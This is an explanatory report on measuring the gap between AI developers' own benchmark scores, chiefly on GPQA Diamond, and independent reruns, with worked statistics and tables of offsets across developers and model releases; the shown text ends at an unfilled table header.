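# Calibrating developer-reported AI benchmark scores against independent reruns

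## Reported scores, independent reruns and anchor models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Companies that build AI models publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Outside organisations such as Epoch AI run some of the same models on the same tests and publish their own scores. The two scores often differ by a few points and occasionally by much more. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points.

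A *reported score* is the developer's own figure for a model on a benchmark. A *rerun score* is an outsider's figure for the same model on the same benchmark, and a model that has both is an *anchor model*. The *offset* is the reported score minus the rerun score, in percentage points. It is positive when the reported score is higher, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose offset is 10 points. If a developer's offset stayed about the same from one model to the next, one could roughly estimate the rerun score of a model that no outsider has tested by subtracting the usual offset from its reported score. There seems to be no published study showing that offsets are that stable.

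Most benchmark scores go unchecked. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings had scores from only one party. Of the 49,865 pairings, 180 (about 0.4%) had scores from both the developer and an outside party.

Developers also reuse each other's scores. A technical report on a new model normally compares it with older rivals. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) randomly sampled 40 such reports, dated 2020 to 2026, on open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). In 22 of the 40, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. In eight, the developers reran the rivals under one setup, as in the Mistral 7B report, and eight included any third-party evaluation. A team that copies a rival's score also copies its offset, so the team ends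 up comparing two scores that each have their own offset.

Two language models coded the reports behind those counts, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation they relied on exists, but no human has yet checked the coding. The sample also leaves out models whose documentation links to no paper. Türkoğlu calls these the least documented, so practice across open-weight models as a whole may well be worse than the sample suggests. The sample offers no evidence about closed commercial models.

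### What the setup contributes

The *setup* is everything besides the model that affects a score: the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the number of attempts, the time and token limits, the question set and the grading. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, who audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, write a score as a chain of functions:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

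From the inside out, D is the dataset, P turns each item into a prompt, I is the run in which the model m produces its answers, E extracts and marks those answers, and A adds up the marks. The model enters only at I, so an alteration elsewhere in the chain can change the score even when the model stays the same.

The auditors' most dramatic example comes from RedSage-Bench, a benchmark whose software stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, one of the ten models in the audit, starts by writing out its reasoning, so the software cut it off before it answered. When the auditors removed this cutoff, gave the model enough room to reason, and stripped out the reasoning before marking, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

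That was a fault, but ordinary choices also differ between implementations. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, two of them from OpenAI. All four word the prompt differently, and their default temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is) ranges from 0 to 1. These differences probably don't matter much for a modern reasoning model on a simple test. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with only 198 questions.

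Older models' scores were more sensitive to how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 15-point gap came from differences in the *harness*, the software that gives a model the benchmark's questions and grades its answers.

Choices about how to run a test matter much more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools to finish a task. An agent needs a *scaffold*, software that supplies its tools and instructions and runs the model in a loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Both scores are fair measurements of different combinations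 of model and scaffold.

Scores can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that some of them returned errors, cut answers short or enforced lower length limits than they advertised. The hosts it tried served the newest model noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem for outside testers who want to publish soon after a release. The connecting software can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on the customer-service test tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most outsiders use.

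A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's can arise without dishonesty. A developer has good reason to show what its model can do under favourable conditions, and it knows its own interface best. An outsider who wants to compare fifty models will prefer one plain setup for all of them, even if it suits some models less well. A developer might also pick whichever setup flatters its model. A reader cannot tell from the offset alone whether the cause is that kind of selection, an honest difference of purpose, or a bug on either side.

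### From two scores to a correction

The method itself takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Most of the work lies in making sure that the two scores belong together.

1. Match the model version. Developers reuse names, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 was the second model to bear that one. A rerun of the chat version also tells one nothing about a score reported for the base model, the version before the developer trained it to converse.
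2. Match the benchmark version. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, exists in an old and a corrected edition. Even the same recipe can yield different questions: when Batzner and colleagues repeated one published evaluation, a change in row order in the data-processing software gave them a different selection of examples.
3. Match the setup as far as the developer discloses it.
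4. Subtract the rerun score from the reported score. This gives the offset, d, for one anchor model.
5. Average d over all the anchor models from that developer on that benchmark.
6. Take the reported score of the unchecked model and subtract the average offset.

In symbols, with n anchor models:

d(i) = reported(i) − rerun(i)

average d = [d(1) + … + d(n)] / n

corrected score = reported score of the new model − average d

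Suppose Anthropic had later reported 70% on GPQA Diamond for a model that nobody reran. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the only anchor, the corrected score would be 70 − 10 = 60%. This is a forecast of what Epoch AI would have measured with its own setup, so forecasting another evaluator's score would require a different offset.

Matching the setup is usually the difficult step, because developers seldom publish enough detail to allow it. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairings that had scores from both the developer and an outside party, looking for the basic settings a rerun would need, such as temperature and the limit on output length. The developers' entries included none of these settings, and the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Epoch AI attributes its 10-point gap on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to differences in settings, but could not be more specific because those who publish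 scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

If a tester could match the developer's setup completely, the two scores would differ only by *sampling error*, the variation from redrawing the questions or the model's random choices, and there would be no offset to carry over. The correction is therefore useful only for the part of the setup that stays hidden, and only if that part doesn't change.

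Offsets have to be averaged within a single benchmark, because the same model's offsets can differ widely between benchmarks. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a new family of language models, reran several rival models under its own protocol to check its harness, and compared the results with the published scores. The median absolute difference across 18 pairs was only about two points. But for one small model, Dream-7B, the offsets were −2.0 points on MMLU, +2.3 on the school mathematics test GSM8K and +13.4 on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. The paper attributes the HumanEval gap to different choices in how the released evaluation script generates and cleans up the model's code. The three offsets average 4.6 points, and subtracting that average would give a poor correction on all three tests.

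This calibration assumes that a model without a rerun would have shown the same offset as the anchor models. A statistical model can weight the anchors and give a range for the estimate, but it still needs some form of this assumption. The assumption can fail if the developer rewrites its prompt between releases or the independent evaluator updates its harness. It may also fail for scores near 100%, which leave little room for a large offset in either direction. Anchor models are also not a random sample of a developer's models. Epoch AI prioritizes leading releases from the main laboratories and can only test models it can run itself, so the models without a rerun may differ systematically from those with one.

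### Epoch AI's benchmarking hub

Many of the available rerun scores come from the Benchmarking Hub, which Epoch AI opened in November 2024. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes how Epoch AI rebuilt the hub in February 2025 on Inspect, an open-source evaluation library from the UK government. Since then the hub has kept the prompt, response and score for each question, as well as the average score.

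In its own runs, Epoch AI leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) empty for every model. On GPQA Diamond and its two competition-style mathematics tests, it asks the model to reason step by step, without showing it any worked examples. It leaves the temperature at the default for the model's interface, which can differ between providers. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. The main chart shows the mean with a band of one standard error on either side.

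Readers can investigate a suspicious offset by opening the logs to see how the harness marked each answer. But copyright discussions have kept the MATH Level 5 logs closed, and for FrontierMath, readers can view only the ten public questions. Epoch AI also publishes its test code, in a form very close to what it ran.

However, the hub contains many scores from evaluations that Epoch did not run, and anyone collecting anchor models could easily mistake these for Epoch's own results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall rating that Epoch AI computes from hub data, draws on 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, counting the old and corrected editions of FrontierMath separately. Scores for another 32 come from external leaderboards, and scores for the remaining 14, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, come from the model developers.

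Only runs that Epoch AI carried out itself can serve as its rerun scores. An MMLU figure on the hub may be the developer's own reported score, and comparing the two would then give an offset of zero. For leaderboard figures, Epoch AI relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify submissions and has less insight into how the runs went. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. That suits a measure of a model's best performance, but an offset should be calculated from the run whose setup is closest to the developer's.

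### A rerun is a reference

The offset between a developer's score and an independent rerun may reflect bias in the rerun as well as error by the developer. Epoch AI compared eight developers' figures with its own, which it treated as a strong estimate of actual accuracy, but it conceded that the comparison would miss any systematic bias in its method.

One such bias comes from strict rules about answer format. On GPQA Diamond, the harness gives marks only for a final answer in the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Each question has four options, so random guessing should earn about 25%. Yet Epoch AI lists two models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, at 15%, and a third, open-mistral-7b, at 13%. They score below chance not because they lack knowledge but because they often put their answers in the wrong format, so even correct answers are marked wrong. A developer with a more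 forgiving marking script would report a higher score for the same responses, and the resulting offset would mostly measure the strictness of the independent evaluator's rule. Strict marking is a choice, though a defensible one, since following instructions is part of being useful.

Outside harnesses also contain bugs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation software, describes a widely used harness that was coded to expect the "unknown" answers in fixed positions in a test of social bias. When users ran it on a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without warning. Only 22.8% of the harnesses in the study could report the uncertainty in their results, so users often have no indication that a difference in scores could be due to chance.

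The reasoning setting can distort the comparison more than either of these. In December 2025, the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect library, ran GPT-5.1 once on GPQA Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* lists a score of 65.2%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. OpenAI reported 88.1%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*. The offset of 22.9 points is far beyond sampling error.

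However, OpenAI's figure is for the model at high reasoning effort. According to Willison (2025), in *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers*, the model's default effort is "none", meaning that it answers without reasoning first. Inspect Evals doesn't give a reasoning setting for its run, but GPT-5.1 finished all 198 questions in about two minutes, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70. Inspect Evals therefore probably used the default setting. If so, the 22.9-point gap comes from running the model without reasoning, and subtracting it from the reported score of OpenAI's next model would wrongly correct for score inflation.

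## GPQA Diamond: eight developers compared on one test

Epoch AI has compared reported and rerun scores for models from eight developers on one test, GPQA Diamond. The full GPQA set has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would help little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Specialists got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out.

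The model reasons through each multiple-choice question without tools or a scaffold, so offsets here are probably fairly small. Each question is worth about half a percentage point.

### Reported and rerun scores

For each developer, Epoch AI chose the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had also run itself. It took the reported scores from release papers, blog posts and model documentation.

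| Model | Developer | Reported | Rerun | Standard error of rerun | p-value | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.59 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.60 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.54 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 0.32 | +2.8 |
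| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | 0.95 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.88 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | 0.32 | −2.7 |

The offsets in the last column, which are simple subtractions, and the averages and error estimates below are not part of Epoch AI's analysis.

Epoch AI used a z-test, which divides the gap between two scores by the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score). For GPT-5, this gives 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and Epoch AI counted anything below 0.05 as significant. None of the eight p-values was close to 0.05. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by sampling many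 answers per question and submitting the most common one.

The eight offsets average +0.7 points, well below the average of about five points in a wider collection of paired scores, and their standard deviation is 1.6. Mistral published no GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Mistral Large's offset of −2.7 is therefore the difference between two scores, neither of which came from the developer. Without it, the average rises to +1.1 and the standard deviation falls to 1.0.

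Six of the remaining seven offsets are positive, and their average is three times its standard error. Developers generally seem to report slightly higher scores, although no single offset stands out. However, one of the seven pairs is probably a mismatch.

### The wrong score for Claude Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can answer directly or after "extended thinking", a stretch of written reasoning. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic showed the GPQA Diamond score in an image and stated that it was for extended thinking with a limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments). Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1*, had the model transcribe the image, which gave 80.9%, up from 79.6% for Claude Opus 4.

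The 74.9% in Epoch AI's table matches the score without extended thinking that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 when it announced that model in May 2025. Epoch AI seems to have paired the older model's score with a rerun of the newer one.

Replacing 74.9 with 80.9 raises the offset from 1.7 to 7.7 points. The z-score becomes 2.4 and the p-value about 0.016, which is significant by Epoch AI's own test. But the replacement is only fair if the rerun also used extended thinking, which is unclear. A larger Epoch AI dataset has a separate entry for "Claude Opus 4.1 (32k thinking)", so the plain name may refer to a run without extended thinking. In that case, the rerun has no reported score to compare it with.

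Vals AI, an evaluation company, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 76.3% with thinking and 70.0% without on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. Epoch AI's 73.2% is about halfway between these scores, so this second independent rerun is inconclusive.

It is safest to drop the pair. The remaining six models have an average offset of +1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.1. With so few models, the average now falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The tendency may well be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

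### What the z-test can miss

The z-test can only detect large offsets. For GPT-5, a gap would have to exceed 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.3 points to count as significant, and for DeepSeek R1 it would have to exceed 6.3. A developer could consistently report scores three points above those from independent reruns without any gap counting as significant.

This threshold is higher than it needs to be, because the standard error includes a kind of luck that mostly cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the chance error in a score into two parts. One comes from which questions happened to get into the test, and the other from which answers the model happened to give. With n questions and K runs:

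variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second part. The first part matters for judging how good a model is at science in general, since another 198 questions might have been easier. But OpenAI and Epoch AI gave GPT-5 the same 198 questions, so unusually hard questions would have lowered both scores.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that when a model is compared with itself, the question variance of the difference is zero, leaving twice the answer variance. The cancellation is exact only if the same questions are hard under both setups, and a prompt might help with chemistry more than with physics. This hardly matters for calibration, because the aim is to predict another score on the same 198 questions rather than on new ones.

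GPT-5's figures show how much of the error cancels. For a single run of questions marked right or wrong, the binomial formula gives the whole standard error:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.845 × 0.155 / 198) = 0.026, or 2.6 points

Epoch AI usually averages 16 runs on this test. If all the luck lay in the model's answers, 16 runs would cut the error to a quarter, about 0.6 points. Epoch AI's standard error for GPT-5 is 2.2, so most of it must come from the questions. Assuming that Epoch AI did use 16 runs and calculated the error from each question's average mark, one can solve for the two parts:

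question variance + answer variance = 0.845 × 0.155 = 0.131

question variance + answer variance / 16 = 0.022² × 198 = 0.096

answer variance = (0.131 − 0.096) × 16/15 ≈ 0.037

The run-to-run error is then √(0.037 / 198), or about 1.4 points for one run and 0.3 for an average of 16. A proper paired test would combine the run-to-run errors of both sides and leave the questions out. Its result depends on how many runs OpenAI averaged:

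| Test of GPT-5's offset | Standard error of the offset | Smallest significant offset |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's z-test | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Paired test, one run by OpenAI | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Paired test, 16 runs by OpenAI | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The observed offset of 1.2 points would be significant if OpenAI's score came from 16 runs, but not if it came from one. The combined run-to-run error would have to be below about 0.6 points, which would require at least eight runs by OpenAI. With both sides' scores on every question, an analyst could test the offset directly instead of inferring the errors.

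A score can give some indication of how many runs produced it. In a single run on 198 questions, 169 correct answers make 85.4% and 170 make 85.9%, so OpenAI's 85.7% can't come from one run. If OpenAI counted every question equally, it averaged at least three. By the same reasoning, Meta's 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick needs at least four. A single run of Maverick has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so with four runs by Meta and 16 by Epoch AI, the offset of 2.8 points would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, yet the z-test gave it a p-value of 0.32. That offset deserved closer examination, even though it is the largest of the eight and the largest of any eight will tend to look impressive.

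Epoch AI may have based its scores for three other models, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a single run each. Its standard errors for them match the binomial error of a single run, and their rerun scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers (145, 142 and 168). If so, even a paired test could not detect an offset as small as Gemini's 1.6 points.

### One model per developer

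Even a perfectly measured offset for one model would not give a developer's usual offset. An offset has at least three ingredients:

offset = developer's usual difference + difference peculiar to this model + run-to-run error

More runs shrink the last term, but data from one model can't separate the first two. Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8-point offset would carry over to the next Llama if it came from a prompt that Meta uses for all its models, but not if it came from a fault at the company that hosted Maverick for the rerun. Epoch AI's ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same test is a reason not to treat any one model as typical of its developer.

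The spread across the table doesn't show that developers differ either. For the other models with averaged reruns, a single run has an error of between 1.4 and 2.4 points, estimated in the same way as for GPT-5. If each developer had reported one run, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The table also includes only each developer's strongest models, which probably get the most careful testing from both developers and independent evaluators. Smaller or older models might show larger offsets.

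### Prompts, temperatures and hosts

Scores can differ by a few points even when the model and benchmark stay the same. In Epoch AI's gpt-oss experiment, they ranged from 74% to 80% across settings. Epoch AI judged that spread not significant on so small a test, but every setting used the same 198 questions, so differences in which questions were asked cannot explain it.

Epoch AI's better evidence is that it saw variation in this range even when it repeated the same implementation. With a run-to-run error of two points, ten single runs would typically span about six points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for error bars on model scores, likewise warns that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The gpt-oss experiment therefore gives no reason to think the prompt matters much here, though it could easily have missed an effect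 of one or two points, which would be as large as most of the offsets in the eight-developer table.

Hosting seems to matter more. Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs for each combination of model and host. Every model's score depended on the host, although the size of the effect varied. Some causes were mundane. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to do the test properly, and several hosts set lower limits. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from the service that routed the requests, so gpt-oss performed the same there at all three levels of effort.

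Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. That suits a study of hosts but exaggerates the effect on ordinary reruns, because Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score on its benchmarking hub. Retries help less when an answer arrives cut short or the host silently ignores a setting.

These faults mostly lower the rerun score, so they raise the offset and make the developer's reported score look too high. Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 are open-weight models that outsiders can reach through several hosts, while a developer normally tests its own deployment. For these models, part of any offset may come from the host and could disappear if the evaluator switched to another one.

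### A second evaluator

Vals AI also tested four of the eight models, in what seem to be the same versions. Its prompts are close to those in the original GPQA paper, and it runs the test both with and without five worked examples.

| Model | Reported | Offset from Epoch AI's rerun | Vals AI's rerun | Offset from Vals AI's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | +1.2 | 85.61 | +0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | +0.5 | 88.13 | −0.6 |
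| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | +2.8 | 69.44 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 71.1 | +0.4 | 70.20 | +0.9 |

For these four models, the average offset is +1.2 against Epoch AI and +0.2 against Vals AI. Maverick's offset almost disappears against Vals AI, so Meta's way of testing is unlikely to be the main reason for its offset against Epoch AI. The host, the prompt or chance may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's rerun.

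An evaluator's score for the same model can change. A later model page from Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 86%, compared with 84.5% in the eight-developer table. The newer figure reduces the offset from 1.2 points to about zero, or perhaps slightly below. Anyone who had used the earlier offset to correct another OpenAI score would have relied on a difference that later disappeared.

Google's offset also depends on who does the rerun. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asked how Google had obtained 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models. The user's own runs, with an OpenAI harness, scored three to four points lower, as did those of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's table lists the same 86.4%, but with an offset of only 1.6 points. One forum post is weak evidence, but the disagreement is as large as most of the offsets under study. Vals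 AI's results can't resolve this disagreement because its Gemini 2.5 Pro entry is for an experimental version. Comparing that entry with the 86.4% would produce a spurious offset of 5.6 points.

### Newer pairs

Vals AI kept testing new models into 2026, so its scores can extend the comparison. It measured 86.6% for GPT-5.1, 1.5 points below OpenAI's 88.1%. This supports the suspicion that Inspect Evals got a much lower score, 65.2%, because it ran the model without reasoning.

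Two websites that collect benchmark results, There's An AI For That and AI Stats, list the developers' scores for other recent models. These figures are second-hand, so the offsets are rougher than those in Epoch AI's comparison.

| Model | Reported (second-hand) | Vals AI's rerun | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9 | 91.67 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.4 | 87.88 | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 89.65 | +1.7 |
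| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 95.45 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 91.67 | +1.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 90.4 | 87.37 | +3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 90.15 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 93.18 | +0.4 |

The average offset is +1.5 points and seven of the eight are positive, which fits the weak tendency in the older data. The reasoning settings may not match, though. Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort level but gives no level for Claude Opus 4.7, which has the largest offset. Using a different evaluator's score can also change an offset's sign. According to LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, Artificial Analysis's score for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 94.1% in June 2026, which makes Google's offset +0.2 instead of −1.2.

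### Near the ceiling

By 2026 the best models scored close to 100%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. Some of those seven questions may have no right answer. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16, could be invalid. If the estimate is right, leading models already give the official answer to many of the invalid questions, and the last few points are weak evidence of scientific ability.

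Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the company's overall index, and GPQA is not among them.

The ceiling limits how large a positive offset can be. If a rerun gives 96.3%, the developer's score can be at most 3.7 points higher. The offset also shrinks as scores rise if a developer's setup corrects a fixed share of the answers that a model would get wrong in an independent rerun. GPT-5's rerun had 15.5% wrong answers, and OpenAI's score was 1.2 points higher, so the share would be about 8%. For a model with 3.7% wrong answers, the same share gives an offset of 0.3 points, which is less than one question. Subtracting 1.2 points from that model's developer-reported score would be about four times the correction needed.

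The newer pairs don't follow this pattern. Their offsets are at least as large in points as those of 2025, and larger relative to the remaining errors. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 9.85% of questions incorrectly in Vals AI's run and 5.8% in Anthropic's reported result, a 41% reduction in errors. At a rerun score of 70%, the same four-point difference would reduce errors by only about 13%. Such a large relative difference is a reason to check the reasoning settings before blaming the developer's prompt or marking.

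New anchor models on this test will also become scarcer. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new releases.

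## Successive models from the same developer

The eight-developer comparison includes only one model per developer, so it can't show whether an offset carries over from one release to the next. Testing this requires several models from the same developer, in order of release, each with a reported score and a rerun score. *Drift* is the change in the offset across such a series.

### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1

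Anthropic's series on GPQA Diamond begins in October 2024 with a 10-point offset for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance is a poor explanation for an offset that large. The calculation used earlier for GPT-5 puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run-to-run error at about 2 points for a single run, or at most 2.6 allowing for rounding in Epoch AI's published error of 3 points. Even if Anthropic ran the test only once, the offset is more than three times the combined error of the two scores.

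Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, with a reported score of 74.9% and a rerun score of 73.2%. If someone had taken 10 points as Anthropic's usual offset and subtracted it from the reported score, the result would have been 64.9%, which is 8.3 points below the rerun. The reported score is only 1.7 points above it.

That is a single pair, and probably the mismatched one discussed earlier, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.1 with thinking. Epoch AI has also published a list of its GPQA Diamond runs up to September 2025, which contains three scores for Opus 4.1 (73%, 77% and 77%) but no labels for thinking. Whether the correction helps depends on which two numbers one compares:

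| Reported score | Rerun score | Miss after subtracting 10 | Miss with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.9 (probably Opus 4, no thinking) | 73.2 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 80.9 (Opus 4.1, thinking) | 77 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 80.9 (Opus 4.1, thinking) | 73.2 | 2.3 | 7.7 |

Comparing 80.9% with 77% is probably fairest, since thinking tends to raise scores on this test and the higher reruns are the most likely to have used it. The correction still increases the error in that comparison, though by less. The corrected score looks accurate against 73.2%, but probably only because a rerun without thinking scores lower by about the size of the correction.

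This can easily mislead, as it does with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 83.4%, according to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, which reproduces a table that Anthropic published two months after the release. Epoch AI's list has a single run of the model, at 74%, which gives an offset of 9.4 points. Anyone using the 10-point correction would have concluded that Anthropic's offset had held steady for almost a year. But Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a later page that compares several models, lists Anthropic's model of the same date at 82%, which reduces the offset to 1.4 points. The run at 74% probably had thinking turned off.

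### Pairs close enough to compare

The table below includes the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models whose scores seem to match reasonably well. All the reruns are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Released | Thinking in reported score | Developer's runs (minimum) | Reported | Rerun | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | None | 1 | 65 | 55 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Up to 64,000 tokens | 3 | 79.6 | 76 | +3.6 |
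| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | Up to 64,000 tokens | 4 | 80.9 | 77 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | Probably on | 5 | 83.4 | 82 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Probably on | 3 | 87.0 | 86 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Probably on | 4 | 91.3 | 91 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Probably on | 3 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Probably on | 1 | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
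| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Probably on | 1 | 91.9 | 93 | −1.1 |

Some of the reported scores are second-hand. Those for Opus 4 and 4.1 come from Willison's transcription, those for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Kellogg, and the one for Opus 4.6 comes from *Claude Opus 4.6 vs 4.5 Benchmarks (Explained)*, a blog post by the software company Vellum. The newest reruns, including those for Anthropic's last two models, come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* and similar pages, which round scores to whole percentages. An offset of +0.3 calculated from these rounded scores could therefore be anything from −0.2 to +0.8.

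Developers rarely state how many runs they averaged, so the table gives the smallest number that could have produced each score, calculated as for GPT-5. The true number may be higher. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by a former contributor to OpenAI's benchmark work, reports that Anthropic switched between averaging five and ten runs on GPQA for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

Where Epoch AI lists several reruns of a model, the table uses the highest score, on the assumption that this run involved the most thinking. This makes the offsets slightly too small, because the highest score also partly reflects luck.

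Some pairs are too doubtful to include. Epoch AI lists scores of 84%, 67% and 85% for the March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google is unlikely to have released a model 17 points worse and fixed it within a month, so the May score probably reflects a faulty run or a different setting. Inspect Evals' run of GPT-5.1 is also excluded because it probably used no reasoning.

None of the nine pairs meets a strict standard for a clean comparison, which would require both sides to publish the prompt, temperature, thinking limit and number of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model whose thinking setting is certain on both sides, because it had no thinking mode. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers its run data for download under an open licence, but anyone extending the series would still have to find the developers' settings.

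### No usable pairs in mathematics

Comparing scores on a second benchmark would show whether the pattern is specific to GPQA Diamond. Developers and Epoch AI both publish mathematics scores, but they mostly use different questions, which limits the comparison.

Developers usually report scores on AIME, an American school math competition. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* instead lists OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version with different questions. Gemini 3 Pro's reported score on AIME 2025 without tools is 95.0%, according to R&D World, and Epoch AI gives it 91% on the mock exam. Because the two scores come from different exams, the four-point difference can't be used as an offset to adjust developer-reported scores.

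FrontierMath comes closer, but Epoch AI corrected its problem set after OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on the easier tiers in December 2025. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* now shows results on the corrected version.

OpenAI's AIME scores would be hard to compare across models even if the questions were identical, because its testing method changed. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers for o1 and the most common of eight for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently stopped this kind of voting and given the model tools. Voting and tools can both raise a score, so an offset measured on o1 would have been little use for o3 or GPT-5.

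### Predicting each offset from the earlier ones

The nine GPQA pairs allow six predictions. Each prediction is the next model's reported score minus the average of the developer's earlier offsets, as someone using the method at the time would have calculated it. OpenAI has only one model in the table, so the method can't be tested on its scores.

| Model | Actual offset | Average of earlier offsets | Miss with correction | Miss without |
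|---|---|---|---|---|
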